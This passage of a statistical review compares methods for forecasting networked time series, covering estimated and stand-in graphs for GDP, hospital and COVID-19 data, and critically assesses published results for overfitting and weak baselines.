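|---|---|---|---|---|
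| 10 nodes, sparse random graph | 256 | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| | 1,024 | 82% | 94% | 77% |
| | 2,048 | 82% | 98% | 80% |
| 10 nodes, denser random graph | 256 | 42% | 77% | 32% |
| | 1,024 | 42% | 94% | 39% |
| | 2,048 | 43% | 97% | 42% |
| Ring of 25 nodes | 1,024 | 90% | 99% | 89% |

The last column shows how edge recovery affects the forecast. Suppose a node has k true neighbours whose values are independent with variance 1, and the forecaster averages over m supposed neighbours, of which t are true. If the forecaster refits the coefficient, this average explains a fraction t²/(km) of the variance that the average over the true neighbours would explain. That fraction is the share of true edges found (t/k) times the share of found edges that are true (t/m). The loss is smaller if neighbouring series are correlated.

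With eight times as many dates, the method removed most of the false edges on the denser graphs but found hardly any more of the true ones. One likely reason is that a node with many neighbours gives each of them a small weight, and the clustering step may group these weak edges with the indirect ones. A ring is an easy case because all its edges have the same weight. Shelley and colleagues did not compare forecasts from the estimated and true networks in these simulations. They tested forecasting on hospital data, where the estimated network did somewhat better than one based on distance.

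### Searching for a graph that forecasts well

Knight and colleagues searched random graphs of 35 OECD countries for one that gave accurate forecasts, without trying to determine which links were real. Their data covered 52 years, with 20.8% of the values missing because some countries' records began late. They generated 10,000 graphs, linking each pair of countries with probability 0.15. For each graph, they fitted models to the first 50 years and forecast the 51st. They kept the graph with the smallest forecast error in a model with two lags, two stages of neighbours at each lag and coefficients shared by all countries.

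The selected graph had 97 edges, and the United States, Mexico and Sweden each had eight neighbours. With this graph fixed, Knight and colleagues used the BIC to choose a smaller model with four coefficients, which used neighbours only at the first lag. They refitted it to 51 years of data and forecast the 52nd. Its squared errors summed to 5.7, compared with 8.1 for the separate autoregressions and 26.2 for the VAR.

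The 52nd year was not used to choose the graph, so this is an out-of-sample test, but the year was unusually calm. Knight and colleagues had divided each series by its standard deviation, and the fitted model's typical error within the sample was 0.89 on this scale. In an ordinary year, the squared errors of 35 countries would therefore sum to about 35 × 0.89², or 28. The actual sum was a fifth of that. Separate autoregressions also did well that year, and a difference of 2.4 between the two models could easily reverse in the next. The comparison also lacks a pooled model without neighbours, which would show how much of the gain came from the graph.

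A further doubt is that the larger estimated coefficient, 0.28 for stage-2 neighbours against −0.13 for direct neighbours, may reflect a common business cycle, which many other graphs would have captured too. In a random graph with this many edges, a country has on average between five and six direct neighbours and about 17 stage-2 neighbours. Those 17 are half of all the other countries, so their average is close to a world average.

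Choosing the best of many graphs makes its forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose that no graph is of any use, and that the errors of 10,000 graphs in one year vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1, around 11.5, the pooled model's error without neighbours in the 51st year. The smallest error will on average be 3.85 standard deviations below the mean, or about 7.7. The best graph appears to cut the error by a third, but this gain will vanish the following year. Averaging the errors over 25 independent years before choosing would reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 and the false gain to about 7%. A forecaster who searches many graphs therefore needs a long selection period and later data on which to test the chosen graph.

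Nason and Palasciano (2025), in *Forecasting UK consumer price inflation with RaGNAR*, apply the same idea month by month. They fit GNAR models on a large set of random graphs and forecast each month with the graphs that have performed best. They report smaller out-of-sample errors than those of standard benchmark models. Repeating the choice over many months is a much better test than a single year, because a graph that forecast well by luck in one month is tested again in the next.

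### Estimating the links and the lag effects together

The forecaster can also treat the entries of W as unknown coefficients and estimate them along with the network effects. Only the product of a network effect and a weight affects the forecast, so the forecaster has to fix the scale, for instance by making each row of W sum to one. With a single lag, this approach doesn't reduce the number of free coefficients, because each possible edge still has its own, as in a VAR.

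Estimating the network takes fewer coefficients than a VAR when several lags share the same links. A VAR for 33 economies with four lags has 4,356 coefficients, not counting constants. If the lags share one table of links, W, and differ only in a network effect and an own-lag effect, there are 1,056 possible links and a handful of other coefficients. The model is linear in the links when the lag effects are fixed, and linear in the lag effects when the links are fixed, so the forecaster can estimate one set at a time and alternate until the estimates settle. Even 1,056 links are too many for a short record, so the method still needs a penalty or another form of shrinkage. It also assumes that the relative importance of the neighbours is the same at every lag.

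Mlikota's model, discussed earlier for supply chains with a known network, has this form and also works when the network is unknown. Mlikota estimated a network from macroeconomic series for OECD countries and reported smaller out-of-sample one-step forecast errors than a factor model produced. A factor model is an apt comparison because a few common factors are the main alternative explanation for why economies move together.

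### Network models on data without a network

An estimated graph can improve forecasts even when the data come from a process without a sparse network. Boetti, Nunes and Knight (2025), in *Long memory network time series*, tested this with long-memory series, whose correlations fade much more slowly than in an ordinary autoregression. They extend GNAR with two models, FIGNAR, which adds long memory to the output of a GNAR process, and GNARFI, which adds it to the innovations that drive the process.

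They first measured how much knowing the graph helps. They simulated 200 dates on the five-node graph and compared their models, which were given the true graph, with vector models that used no graph. The table shows how much larger the vector models' mean squared errors were, averaged over 100 runs.

| Steps ahead | Extra error, FIGNAR data | Extra error, GNARFI data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 12.6% |
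| 2 | 5.9% | −0.2% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5.3% | −0.2% |
| 6 | 5.4% | −0.1% |
| 8 | 3.5% | −2.3% |
| 10 | 2.2% | −0.5% |

The graph's advantage lasts for several steps and then shrinks for FIGNAR data, while for GNARFI data it is large at one step and absent after that. These figures use the more stable of two estimation methods. With the other, the vector model's errors were 9% to 23% larger at every horizon, but more than 5% of the fits failed to converge. With only five nodes, the graph removes few coefficients from the model, so one could not expect much larger gains.

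Boetti and colleagues then simulated 200 dates of five series from long-memory vector models in which every series depends on every other and the innovations are correlated. They fitted their network models on the complete graph, on a graph from the time series graphical lasso, and on one from a search through random graphs. The search used ordinary GNAR models with many lags, because long-memory models take too long to fit thousands of times. The one-step mean squared errors were:

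| Model | FIGNAR or its vector version | GNARFI or its vector version |
|---|---|---|
| Vector model, the true form | 9.15 | 11.34 |
| No neighbours | 8.97 | 10.45 |
| Graphical lasso graph | 8.45 | 9.86 |
| Complete graph | 8.38 | 9.76 |
| Graph from the search | 8.15 | 8.94 |

The vector models have the right form and still forecast worst, because 200 dates are too few to estimate them well. In the second column, more than 5% of the vector fits also failed to converge. Much of the improvement comes from adding a single coefficient for the average of all the other series, which amounts to using a complete graph and requires no graph estimation. The graphical lasso did slightly worse than the complete graph. Only the search did better, by 3% in the first column and 8% in the second. Boetti and colleagues describe the search as a comparison of prediction errors and mention no separate test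 period for it, so some of its lead may come from overfitting. Five nodes allow only 1,024 undirected graphs, which limits that risk.

The gains were smaller on real wind data. Boetti and colleagues used three years of daily wind speeds at 12 Irish stations to forecast the following week. They fitted FIGNAR with one lag, direct neighbours, and separate own-lag and long-memory coefficients for each station. Its errors were between 0.588 and 0.590 whether they used the complete graph, either kind of estimated graph, or a tree linking nearby stations.

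The choice of graph mattered more for the volatility of 14 European stock indices over five days. A two-lag FIGNAR model had an error of 0.329 without neighbours, 0.319 on the complete graph, 0.316 on either estimated graph and 0.302 on a graph of neighbouring countries. In both applications, Boetti and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of graph and model on the same few days and highlighted those with the smallest errors. Because they used the test days to select these combinations, the errors would probably be larger on new data.

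### Links that switch can stay hidden

All these methods estimate links from the covariances between series, at the same date or at different dates. If the links change over time, these covariances can be misleading even in a long record. In Krampe's three-node example, node 3 switches between following node 1 and node 2, and the true coefficient is 1 while an edge is in use. Each edge is in use only half the time, so the covariance between node 3 and the previous value of node 1 is half the variance of node 1.

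The switching also raises the variance of node 3 to 102 if the innovations have variance 1, and 100 of that comes from the jumps between the two nodes' means of 10 and −10. Node 3's correlation with the previous value of node 1 is therefore 0.5/√102, or about 0.05. With 500 dates, a correlation must exceed about 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level, so the forecaster would detect this link only about one time in five. Node 3's spurious correlation with its own previous value is 0.88.

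A VAR does somewhat better because node 3's own past absorbs most of the jumps. The coefficient of node 1 is then 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.21, and with only two candidate neighbours the forecaster would detect it about two times in three. Among 100 unrelated candidates, at least one would typically look just as strong by chance, and a lasso penalty large enough to exclude it would often exclude the true neighbours too.

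A record of which edge was in use at each date would remove the difficulty. The forecaster could regress node 3 on the previous value of whichever node it was following, and with 500 dates could estimate the coefficient of 1 with a standard error of about 0.004.

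## When the observed network is only a stand-in: trade, geography and hospital data

Trade statistics and maps are easy to obtain, but they don't record how a slump or an infection passes from one node to another. A forecaster who uses them as the network assumes that influence follows them closely enough. In a simulation, we can check this by repeating the forecast with the true graph. Nobody has the true graph for real data, so the forecaster can't calculate how much error the stand-in adds and can only compare the model with one that uses a different network or none.

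Suppose a model without a network has a squared error of 1.00 and a stand-in network lowers it to 0.90. The stand-in is then useful, unless the gain comes from chance or from some other difference between the models. But we still don't know how much lower the error would be with the true graph, which might have given 0.89 or 0.50. If a second stand-in gives 0.85, the true graph would do at least as well, provided the model has the right form and its coefficients are well estimated. The first stand-in's error is then at least 0.05 higher than the true graph's. Comparing networks can therefore set only a lower limit on this excess error.

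### Trade shares and GDP

In the GDP forecasts for 33 economies, Krampe compared a VAR with LNAR and the edge-wise model, choosing the number of lags for each by BIC. GDP data are quarterly but trade data are annual, so Krampe held the trade shares constant within each year and used the 2014 shares for the eight quarters of 2015 and 2016. The errors are in log GDP, so an error of 0.03 is about 3%.

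The squared errors over all economies and quarters summed to 0.23 for the VAR, 0.21 for LNAR and 0.17 for the edge-wise model, so the typical error was about 2.9% of GDP for the VAR and 2.5% for the edge-wise model. The next table gives the squared errors by horizon, summed over the economies and multiplied by 100.

| Quarters ahead | VAR | LNAR | Edge-wise model | LNAR against VAR | Edge-wise against VAR |
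|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | −26% | −35% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 | −27% | −28% |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.98 | −20% | −25% |
| 4 | 2.18 | 1.87 | 1.49 | −14% | −32% |
| 5 | 2.87 | 2.58 | 2.07 | −10% | −28% |
| 6 | 3.81 | 3.69 | 2.75 | −3% | −28% |
| 7 | 5.27 | 4.95 | 4.40 | −6% | −17% |
| 8 | 5.90 | 5.79 | 4.28 | −2% | −27% |

LNAR's advantage over the VAR almost disappears by the eighth quarter, while the edge-wise model keeps most of its lead. But the eight quarters are not separate tests, because all the forecasts start from the end of 2014. Krampe also added up the growth forecasts to get GDP, so an error in forecast growth for early 2015 carries into every later quarter.

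The results by country are much less clear. The edge-wise model had the smallest error for 16 economies, the VAR for 11 and LNAR for 6. In direct comparisons with the VAR, the edge-wise model did better for 18 of the 33 economies and LNAR for 16, which is about what coin tosses would give. The large total gain comes from one part of the world, as we can see by adding up Krampe's country figures (again multiplied by 100):

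| Economies | VAR | LNAR | Edge-wise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand | 10.13 | 5.99 | 1.68 |
| Brazil | 6.90 | 8.44 | 7.24 |
| The other 24 | 5.51 | 6.38 | 7.87 |
| Total | 22.53 | 20.80 | 16.80 |

Brazil accounts for 31% of the VAR's error and 43% of the edge-wise model's. The country was in a deep recession, and all three models missed its GDP by about 9% on average. Because these errors are similar, including Brazil mostly obscures the differences between the models. Without Brazil, the edge-wise model's error would be 39% below the VAR's instead of 25%.

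The Asian economies matter more for the comparison. Singapore and Korea alone account for 98% of the edge-wise model's net gain, and outside the eight Asian economies both network models did worse than the VAR. These eight trade heavily with each other, so the VAR's errors for them probably have a common cause and are closer to one observation than eight. A different starting date could easily have given a different ranking.

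The edge-wise model's gain is still interesting because the network is so dense that the model has as many coefficients per lag as the VAR. If the trade shares had never changed, least squares would have rescaled the coefficients and the forecasts would have been identical, so the gain must come from changes in the shares over time, unless the BIC chose different numbers of lags for the two models. China's share of its neighbours' trade was far larger in 2014 than in the 1980s. The edge-wise model lets China's influence grow in proportion, while the VAR uses something like its average influence over 35 years. This would explain why the gains are in Asia, but Krampe did not test it. One test would be to repeat the forecasts from many starting dates, once with the actual shares and once with each share fixed at its average.

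LNAR's gain is harder to attribute to trade. LNAR has far fewer coefficients than the VAR, which should improve its forecasts even if the trade weights are useless. Krampe did not compare it with separate autoregressions or with an LNAR that weights all partners equally, either of which would show how much the trade shares add.

The trade figures for 2015 and 2016 have since become available, so one could also measure how much carrying the 2014 network forward worsened the forecasts. That would separate the error from predicting the trade network from the rest of the forecast error, but it would not show whether growth spreads mainly through trade.

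### Payments between British industries

Mantziou and colleagues applied GNAR-ex, a model of nodes and edges, to British GDP, using payments between industries as the network. The payments come from Bacs, one of the main systems British businesses use for regular payments. They are an imperfect stand-in for the goods and services that industries buy from each other. Electricity customers, for example, often pay steady amounts under long contracts, while the GDP accounts aim to record electricity when it enters production. Wholesalers and retailers also come between the industry that makes a product and the one that uses it.

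Mantziou and colleagues therefore removed wholesale and retail trade, public administration, health and residential care from the network, leaving 32 of the 38 industry groups. They then deleted every payment link whose correlation with industry GDP was above 0.4 or below −0.4, because highly correlated predictors make the coefficients imprecise. They report that this pruning improved the forecasts significantly. But it removed the links most strongly correlated with GDP, which is an odd choice if the network is meant to represent the supply chain. The resulting network also depends on the series it helps to forecast, so it is not purely outside information.

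The test used nine quarterly releases of GDP data, each ending about six months before its publication. For example, Mantziou and colleagues used the December 2021 release to forecast GDP for July 2021, then compared the forecast with the figure published in March 2022. For each release they tried 36 versions of the model, with one to nine lags and zero to three stages of neighbours. The main competitor was a separate ARIMA model for each industry. ARIMA models add past innovations to an autoregression and can model changes instead of levels. The simplest in the comparison was a random walk with drift, which forecasts the next change as the average past change.

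The best of the 36 versions had a smaller error than the automatically selected ARIMA models for all nine releases. It beat the random walk for five, tied with it for two and lost to it for two. But Mantziou and colleagues identified the best version after seeing the outcome. If 36 independent forecasts had normally distributed errors centred on zero, the smallest error would on average be about 3% of their standard deviation. The 36 versions are not independent, but an error of 0.004%, which the best version achieved twice, is still more likely to be luck than skill. The best version also used seven different numbers of lags across the nine releases, so a forecaster could hardly have picked it in advance. The search through random graphs for the OECD countries had the same problem.

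Averaging over the lags largely avoids the problem, although Mantziou and colleagues included only versions with direct neighbours, partly because these had done best on the same nine releases. The average had less than half the mean error of the selected ARIMA models, but it lost to the random walk more often than it won.

The gain over ARIMA may also have little to do with the network. Mantziou and colleagues removed trend and seasonal patterns before fitting GNAR-ex, but fitted the ARIMA models to the raw series. ARIMA models fitted to the adjusted series would be a fairer baseline. The closest baseline they report is GNAR-ex with zero stages, which ignores other industries' growth but still uses the payments into and out of each industry. Its errors were close to those of the version with direct neighbours, which suggests that the neighbours' growth adds little but doesn't show whether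 the payments help.

### Ventilator beds in English hospitals

A stand-in can also compete with a network estimated from the series. Nason and colleagues modelled the number of COVID-19 patients in mechanical ventilation beds at 140 NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, over 452 days from April 2020 to July 2021. As a stand-in network, they linked all trusts within 120 km of each other, a distance they chose because it gave the smallest forecast error. They report that their models forecast very well compared with established time series models.

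Shelley and colleagues estimated a much sparser network for the same data with their wavelet method. They first dropped 50 trusts whose series failed a test of stationarity and six whose codes were missing from the official list, which left 84. They then fitted a GNAR model with one lag and direct neighbours to the logarithms of the bed counts, once on each network. The mean squared errors, in thousandths, were:

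| Days ahead | Geographic network | Estimated network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6 | 30.5 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 8.1% |

If these errors are on the logarithmic scale, the typical error one day ahead fell from about 18% to 17.5% of the bed count, a small gain for a hospital planner. The estimated network did better even though Shelley and colleagues did not choose it for its forecasts, while Nason and colleagues tuned theirs for forecasting. Taken at face value, the result implies that using the geographic network accounts for 6% or more of the squared error one day ahead.

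There are reasons to be cautious about it. Shelley and colleagues do not state which days, or how many, they forecast. They describe estimating the network from all 452 days, so the test days may have helped to select its edges. The test days may also have helped to select the 120 km limit, but choosing a single distance leaves far less room to fit them than choosing among 3,486 possible edges. Nason and colleagues chose that limit for 140 trusts. With 56 of them gone, most trusts have lost neighbours, and a different distance might forecast better.

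A fairer test would use the earlier part of the record to choose the distance and estimate the edges, then forecast the later part. It should cover more than one wave of the pandemic, because Nason and colleagues found that the dynamics of bed occupancy changed from wave to wave. It should also include a model without neighbours. Shelley and colleagues report only the two network models, so their comparison does not show that either network improves on using the trusts' own past values alone.

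The estimated network does not record how patients or infections move either. It comes from a graph of conditional dependence in which Newcastle's trust has links across much of the North, while several trusts in the Midlands have no links within their region. Shelley and colleagues suggest that these links could reflect shared epidemic pressure, population movements, referral patterns or similar demand, and caution against reading them as patient transfers. A planner would need transfer records to find out which hospitals send patients to each other.

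### Ten networks for the Irish counties

The studies above each rely on one observed network. Armbruster and Reinert (2023) compared ten networks in *Network-based time series modeling for COVID-19 incidence in the Republic of Ireland*, which modelled weekly changes in COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people in Ireland's 26 counties. The true network would be a record of who infected whom. No such record exists, and they knew of no detailed data on weekly travel between counties, so they built networks from shared borders, railway lines, distances and geometric rules. One network linked counties that share a border and also linked each county to the nearest of five cities, as a rough substitute for commuting. Another linked every county to every other.

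They split the data into two phases, 45 weeks with strict restrictions, including a ban on travel between counties, and 107 weeks with fewer or none. For each network and phase, they chose the order of the GNAR model by the BIC. They then used the network with the lowest BIC to forecast the last five weeks of each phase. Errors are absolute and divided by the average absolute weekly change in the county's series.

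| Phase | Best network by BIC | GNAR error | ARIMA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Borders plus nearest city | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Unrestricted | 21 nearest counties | 0.94 | 1.21 |

GNAR's errors were 22% to 26% smaller. But the GNAR models shared coefficients across counties, while each county had its own ARIMA model, and pooling alone could produce a gain of this size. A pooled model without neighbour terms would show whether the network itself helped, but every order that Armbruster and Reinert considered included at least direct neighbours at the first lag.

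They also point to the BIC, which averages 535 for the ARIMA models in the restricted phase but is only 59 for the best GNAR model. These figures cannot be on the same scale, because the ARIMA figure is for one county and an ordinary BIC for all 26 counties together would be many times larger. The forecast errors are therefore the only usable comparison with ARIMA. The study does not compare GNAR with an unrestricted VAR. Armbruster and Reinert describe GNAR on the complete graph as a VAR, but that model still has only one coefficient per lag for the average of all other counties.

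The BIC can still rank the networks against each other, with lower values being better. The table covers eight of the networks. (The nearest-neighbour network used the 11 nearest counties in the restricted phase and the 21 nearest in the other.)

| Network | Average number of neighbours | BIC, restricted | BIC, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbourhood (a sparse geometric rule) | 2.3 | 68.36 | 191.53 |
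| Shared borders | 4.4 | 65.85 | 192.20 |
| Railway lines | 5.0 | 63.85 | 191.76 |
| Delaunay triangulation | 5.2 | 64.22 | 190.92 |
| Borders plus nearest city | 5.4 | 58.91 | 192.56 |
| Nearest counties | 13.5 or 23.5 | 59.12 | 190.07 |
| All counties within 325 km | 24.9 | 61.03 | 190.28 |
| Complete graph | 25.0 | 65.61 | 190.31 |

In the unrestricted phase the values differ little, and the dense networks do slightly better. Armbruster and Reinert conclude that the exact network matters little as long as the density is similar. The restricted phase fits this conclusion less well, because adding the links to the nearest city lowers the BIC from 65.85 to 58.91 but gives each county only one more neighbour on average.

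In the unrestricted phase, the network with the city links has the highest, and therefore worst, BIC of all ten. This suggests that the links did not carry infections through commuting, because if they had, including them should have improved the model more when people were free to travel.

The BIC may also be too unstable in the restricted phase to rank the networks. The 325 km network has 323 of the complete graph's 325 edges, judging by its average number of neighbours. Leaving out two edges, and then allowing for second-stage neighbours, changes the BIC by 4.6, almost half the difference between the best and the worst network. In the longer unrestricted phase, the BICs of the same two graphs differ by only 0.03, as expected of nearly identical networks. The larger differences in the restricted phase may therefore reflect the short record more than the routes of infection.

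When Armbruster and Reinert fitted the models to all 152 weeks together, no network gave visibly better forecasts than the others, and the separate ARIMA models did about as well as any of them.

Armbruster and Reinert also checked whether the fitted models accounted for the similarity between nearby counties. For each week, they calculated Moran's I, which measures how similar the values of nearby nodes are, and compared it with the values obtained after randomly reshuffling the counties. In the restricted phase, Moran's I fell outside the range containing 95% of the reshuffled values in 10 of the 45 weeks, against about 2 expected by chance. After they fitted the model with the city links, it still did so in 8 weeks. In the unrestricted phase, the number was 16 of 107 weeks both before and after fitting, against about 5 expected by chance.

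The models thus left most of the spatial pattern unexplained, possibly because infections followed routes missing from the networks. But the innovations of nearby counties can be correlated even when every edge is right, for instance if a new variant reaches several counties in the same week. A model that uses only past values cannot predict such a shared shock, whatever graph it uses, so we cannot tell from the leftover correlation which explanation is correct.

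## Why a wrong graph can forecast as well as the right one

A hospital planner who wants to stop an infection needs to know which hospitals pass it on, while a forecaster only needs to predict next week's bed counts. The planner should judge an estimated graph by how many of its edges are real, and the forecaster should judge it by its forecast errors. *Duality between predictability and reconstructability in complex systems* (2022) notes that researchers usually treat recovering the graph and predicting the series as separate problems. It reports that success at the two can vary in opposite directions, so a system may become easier to predict while its graph becomes harder to recover.

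### Directions in which the series have not moved

A wrong graph can forecast well because past data determine the dynamics only in the directions in which the series have moved. A direction here is a pattern of values across the nodes, such as B rising while C falls. Many different graphs imply the same dynamics in those directions, so they give the same forecasts as long as the series keep to them.

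In the five-node graph with the larger network effect, B and C are neighbours of each other and of D, and have no other neighbours. If they start with equal values and there are no innovations, they stay equal forever. D responds to the average of A, B and C. A forecaster who wrongly gives B two thirds of the weight in D's equation and C none would therefore make the same forecasts at every horizon as one who uses the correct weights, and no amount of data from this history would reveal the mistake.

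Because B and C are always equal, the values of the five nodes can vary in at most four independent directions. Each direction gives one equation per node, so the history gives at most 20 equations for the 25 entries of G. In every row, the history cannot determine how the weight is split between B and C.

*Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) gives the general condition for noise-free linear systems in continuous time. A single history determines all the coefficients only if the starting values do not lie in a proper invariant subspace, which is a limited set of directions that the system never leaves once it starts there. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) uses the term "visible subspace" for the directions that a history can reach, and shows that the data do not constrain the dynamics outside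 it.

Real data rarely contain exact symmetries like the one between B and C, but they often contain approximate ones. Without new shocks, patterns that fade quickly soon become too small to measure, and the data then provide little information about how the system would respond to them.

### Shocks, interventions and changed networks

Two graphs that give the same forecasts on past data can give different ones when the series move in a new direction. If a shock raises C by one unit and leaves B unchanged, the true model raises the next forecast for D by 0.168, while the model with the wrong graph does not change it. If the shock raises B instead, the wrong graph raises the forecast by 0.335, twice the correct amount. An intervention at one node has the same effect as a shock there.

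The two graphs also lead to different forecasts when the network changes. If C stops influencing D, a forecaster with the true graph can delete the edge from C to D and average over A and B. The wrong graph doesn't have that edge, so a forecaster using it has nothing to delete and keeps making the same forecasts, which are now wrong.

These disturbances also help to recover the graph, because the system's response to them depends on edges that the earlier data could not reveal. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* shows that an experimenter who keeps disturbing a system in sufficiently varied ways learns as much from a single trajectory as the experimental design allows.

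In a network autoregression, innovations disturb the nodes at every date, which limits how far the argument applies. The excess error one step ahead, the trace of (Ĝ − G)M(Ĝ − G)′, can also be written as

λ₁|(Ĝ − G)v₁|² + … + λ_N|(Ĝ − G)v_N|²

where the v's are the eigenvectors of M, each a direction of movement, and each λ is the average squared movement in that direction. An error in G is free only if it affects nothing but directions in which λ is zero. If the innovations are independent across nodes and each has a variance of at least σ², every λ is at least σ². The excess error, summed over the nodes, is then at least σ² times the sum of the squared errors in the entries of G.

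If the innovations in the example were independent with variance 1, giving C's weight to B would raise D's one-step squared error from 1 to 1.06. A wrong graph can therefore forecast nearly as well as the right one, but if it implies a different G, its one-step forecasts will be less accurate.

### A surrogate network for six kinds of dynamics

The best-known demonstration uses systems without innovations. Prasse and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Predicting network dynamics without requiring the knowledge of the interaction graph*, consider models of the form

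dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + sum over j of aᵢⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the state of node i, fᵢ describes how it would change on its own, g describes how one node affects another, and aᵢⱼ is the strength of the influence of j on i. The forecaster knows f and g but not the network.

They simulated six such models on networks taken from real data and recorded every node at 101 time points. To fit a surrogate network, they estimated each node's rate of change between observations and regressed the part that f does not explain on the interaction terms of all the nodes, using the lasso with no negative weights. They then ran the model forward on the surrogate network from the last observation until five times the length of the observation period.

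The table gives the average absolute error over this later period. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true link has a larger weight in the surrogate than a randomly chosen absent link, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Dynamics | Network | Nodes | Average error | Largest values plotted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing species | Food web of a lake | 183 | 0.0018 | 2 | 0.52 |
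| Mutually beneficial species | Insect interactions | 679 | 0.39 | 800 | 0.51 |
| Gene regulation | Yeast genes | 620 | 0.014 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Epidemic | Contacts at an exhibition | 410 | 0.0013 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Coupled oscillators (Kuramoto) | Brain regions | 78 | 0.10 | ±2 | 0.54 |
| Neural firing | Neurons of a worm | 282 | 0.088 | 80 | 0.53 |

The average error was below 1% of the largest values plotted in all the systems except the oscillators, although the surrogate networks were hardly better than chance at identifying links. The forecasts for the oscillators were accurate only until about twice the observation period. Prasse and Van Mieghem attribute this to the oscillators never settling down, whereas the other five systems approach a steady state.

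A wrong graph can forecast well because the states move in very few directions. Prasse and Van Mieghem extracted the 15 main patterns, which they call agitation modes, from the observation period. Combinations of these patterns also reproduced the later states closely, even in the network with 679 nodes. This shows that the later states stayed within the directions found in the observation period, but it is not a forecast, because it uses the later states to calculate how much of each pattern is present.

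In the epidemic model, a surrogate forecasts perfectly if it has the same effect as the true network on each of these patterns. With 15 patterns and 410 nodes, this condition gives 6,150 equations for 168,100 possible link weights, so many different networks satisfy it. The lasso picks a sparse one, which need not resemble the true network. Prasse and Van Mieghem also find that, over a fixed time span, the number of patterns stays about constant as the network grows, so in larger networks the link weights outnumber the equations by even more.

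The patterns depend on the starting state, so a surrogate fitted to one epidemic will forecast less accurately if the next one starts elsewhere. The method may therefore suit the spread of information on social media, which often starts from the same news outlets and influencers, better than local disease outbreaks. Fitting the surrogate to several histories with different starting points improves its forecasts from new ones, and gradually makes it possible to recover the true graph. Control inputs at many nodes could push the states outside the few patterns seen in the fitted data. Whether the method works for networks that change over time, or for processes with random innovations, is an open question.

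The result therefore does not mean that a forecaster using a VAR can ignore the graph. The method also relies on knowing f and g, which include each species' growth rate and each person's recovery rate. A forecaster using a network autoregression has to estimate both the graph and the corresponding coefficients from the same noisy record.

Recovering the graph does not guarantee good forecasts either. Yu and Huang (2024), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, study random neural networks and find that accurate reconstruction leads to accurate predictions when the dynamics are not chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until prediction becomes impossible, even with an accurate reconstruction.

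### COVID-19 forecasts with inferred and observed networks

Achterberg, Prasse and colleagues, from the same group in Delft, had earlier tested an inferred network on real epidemics. In *Comparing the accuracy of several network-based COVID-19 prediction algorithms* (2022), they forecast cumulative cases in the cities of Hubei, China, and in the 12 provinces of the Netherlands during the first wave in 2020. Their main method, NIPA, fits an epidemic model to the case counts and uses the lasso to infer how strongly each region infects every other, without using travel data.

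Two variants add observed traffic, based on commuter data from the Chinese company Baidu and from Statistics Netherlands. The static variant pulls the inferred infection rates towards traffic from before the lockdown. The dynamic variant makes the infection rates between regions proportional to daily traffic, with one multiplier per receiving region, much like the neighbour term in LNAR. Another variant treats each region separately. The table shows the average percentage error over horizons of one to six days.

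| Method | Source of the network | Hubei | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA | Inferred from cases | 12.2% | 3.81% |
| NIPA, static variant | Cases and pre-lockdown traffic | 13.5% | 3.84% |
| NIPA, dynamic variant | Daily traffic | 12.9% | 4.29% |
| NIPA, separate regions | None | 12.9% | 4.87% |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | None | 16.0% | 5.70% |
| Logistic curve | None | 18.6% | 7.35% |

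Forecasts from the inferred network were at least as good as those from the observed ones, although Achterberg and colleagues note that the true infection rates in Hubei could not be recovered from the case counts. This fits both the argument about unexplored directions and the simpler explanation that commuting is a poor proxy for infection, especially after a lockdown. The static variant used traffic figures from before the travel ban and, as one would expect, overestimated the cases in Hubei.

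Achterberg and colleagues conclude that forecasting with a network is better than the alternatives. Their comparison with separate models for each region supports this less strongly than their comparison with the logistic curve. In Hubei, the network reduced the error only from 12.9% to 12.2%, and the separate models did as well as or better than both traffic variants. In the Netherlands, the network reduced the error by 22%, but most of that reduction came from the early weeks. Achterberg and colleagues suggest that infections later spread mostly within provinces.

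They also simulated an epidemic on ten nodes and gave the static variant the true infection rates, each multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 2. With this nearly correct network, the static variant forecast much better than NIPA did with an inferred one. The simulated outbreak began at a single node, so the early data covered few of the directions in which it later moved. Outside information about the graph should be most useful in this situation.

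### Known and learned graphs in neural forecasters

Neural forecasters often learn a graph while they learn to predict, so researchers can compare the learned graph with the true one in simulations. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called NOGI. A neural network describes how fast each node's state changes given its own state and those of its neighbours, and a numerical solver adds up the changes between observations. NOGI learns the link weights together with this network, using a lasso-type penalty.

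The simulations cover particles joined by springs, Kuramoto oscillators, gene regulation and FitzHugh–Nagumo neurons, each on a random graph of 100 nodes. Sun and colleagues compared one-step forecasts from their method using the learned graph with forecasts from the same method using the true graph. They also tested their method without any graph, and MTGNN, a general forecasting network that learns its own graph. The table gives root mean squared errors, with mean absolute errors in brackets.

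| System | NOGI, learned graph | NOGI, true graph | MTGNN | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.0056 (0.0010) | 0.0073 (0.0004) | 0.0369 (0.0223) | 0.0203 (0.0150) |
| Oscillators | 0.0013 (0.0008) | 0.0033 (0.0018) | 0.3046 (0.2772) | 0.0054 (0.0025) |
| Gene regulation | 0.0036 (0.0017) | 0.0105 (0.0037) | 0.0027 (0.0017) | 0.0635 (0.0284) |
| Neurons | 0.0004 (0.0002) | 0.0005 (0.0004) | 0.0088 (0.0075) | 0.0036 (0.0017) |

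The learned graph gave the smaller root mean squared error in all four systems. NOGI also ranked the true edges above the absent ones almost perfectly in each system, so the two versions must differ mainly in their weights rather than in which edges they include.

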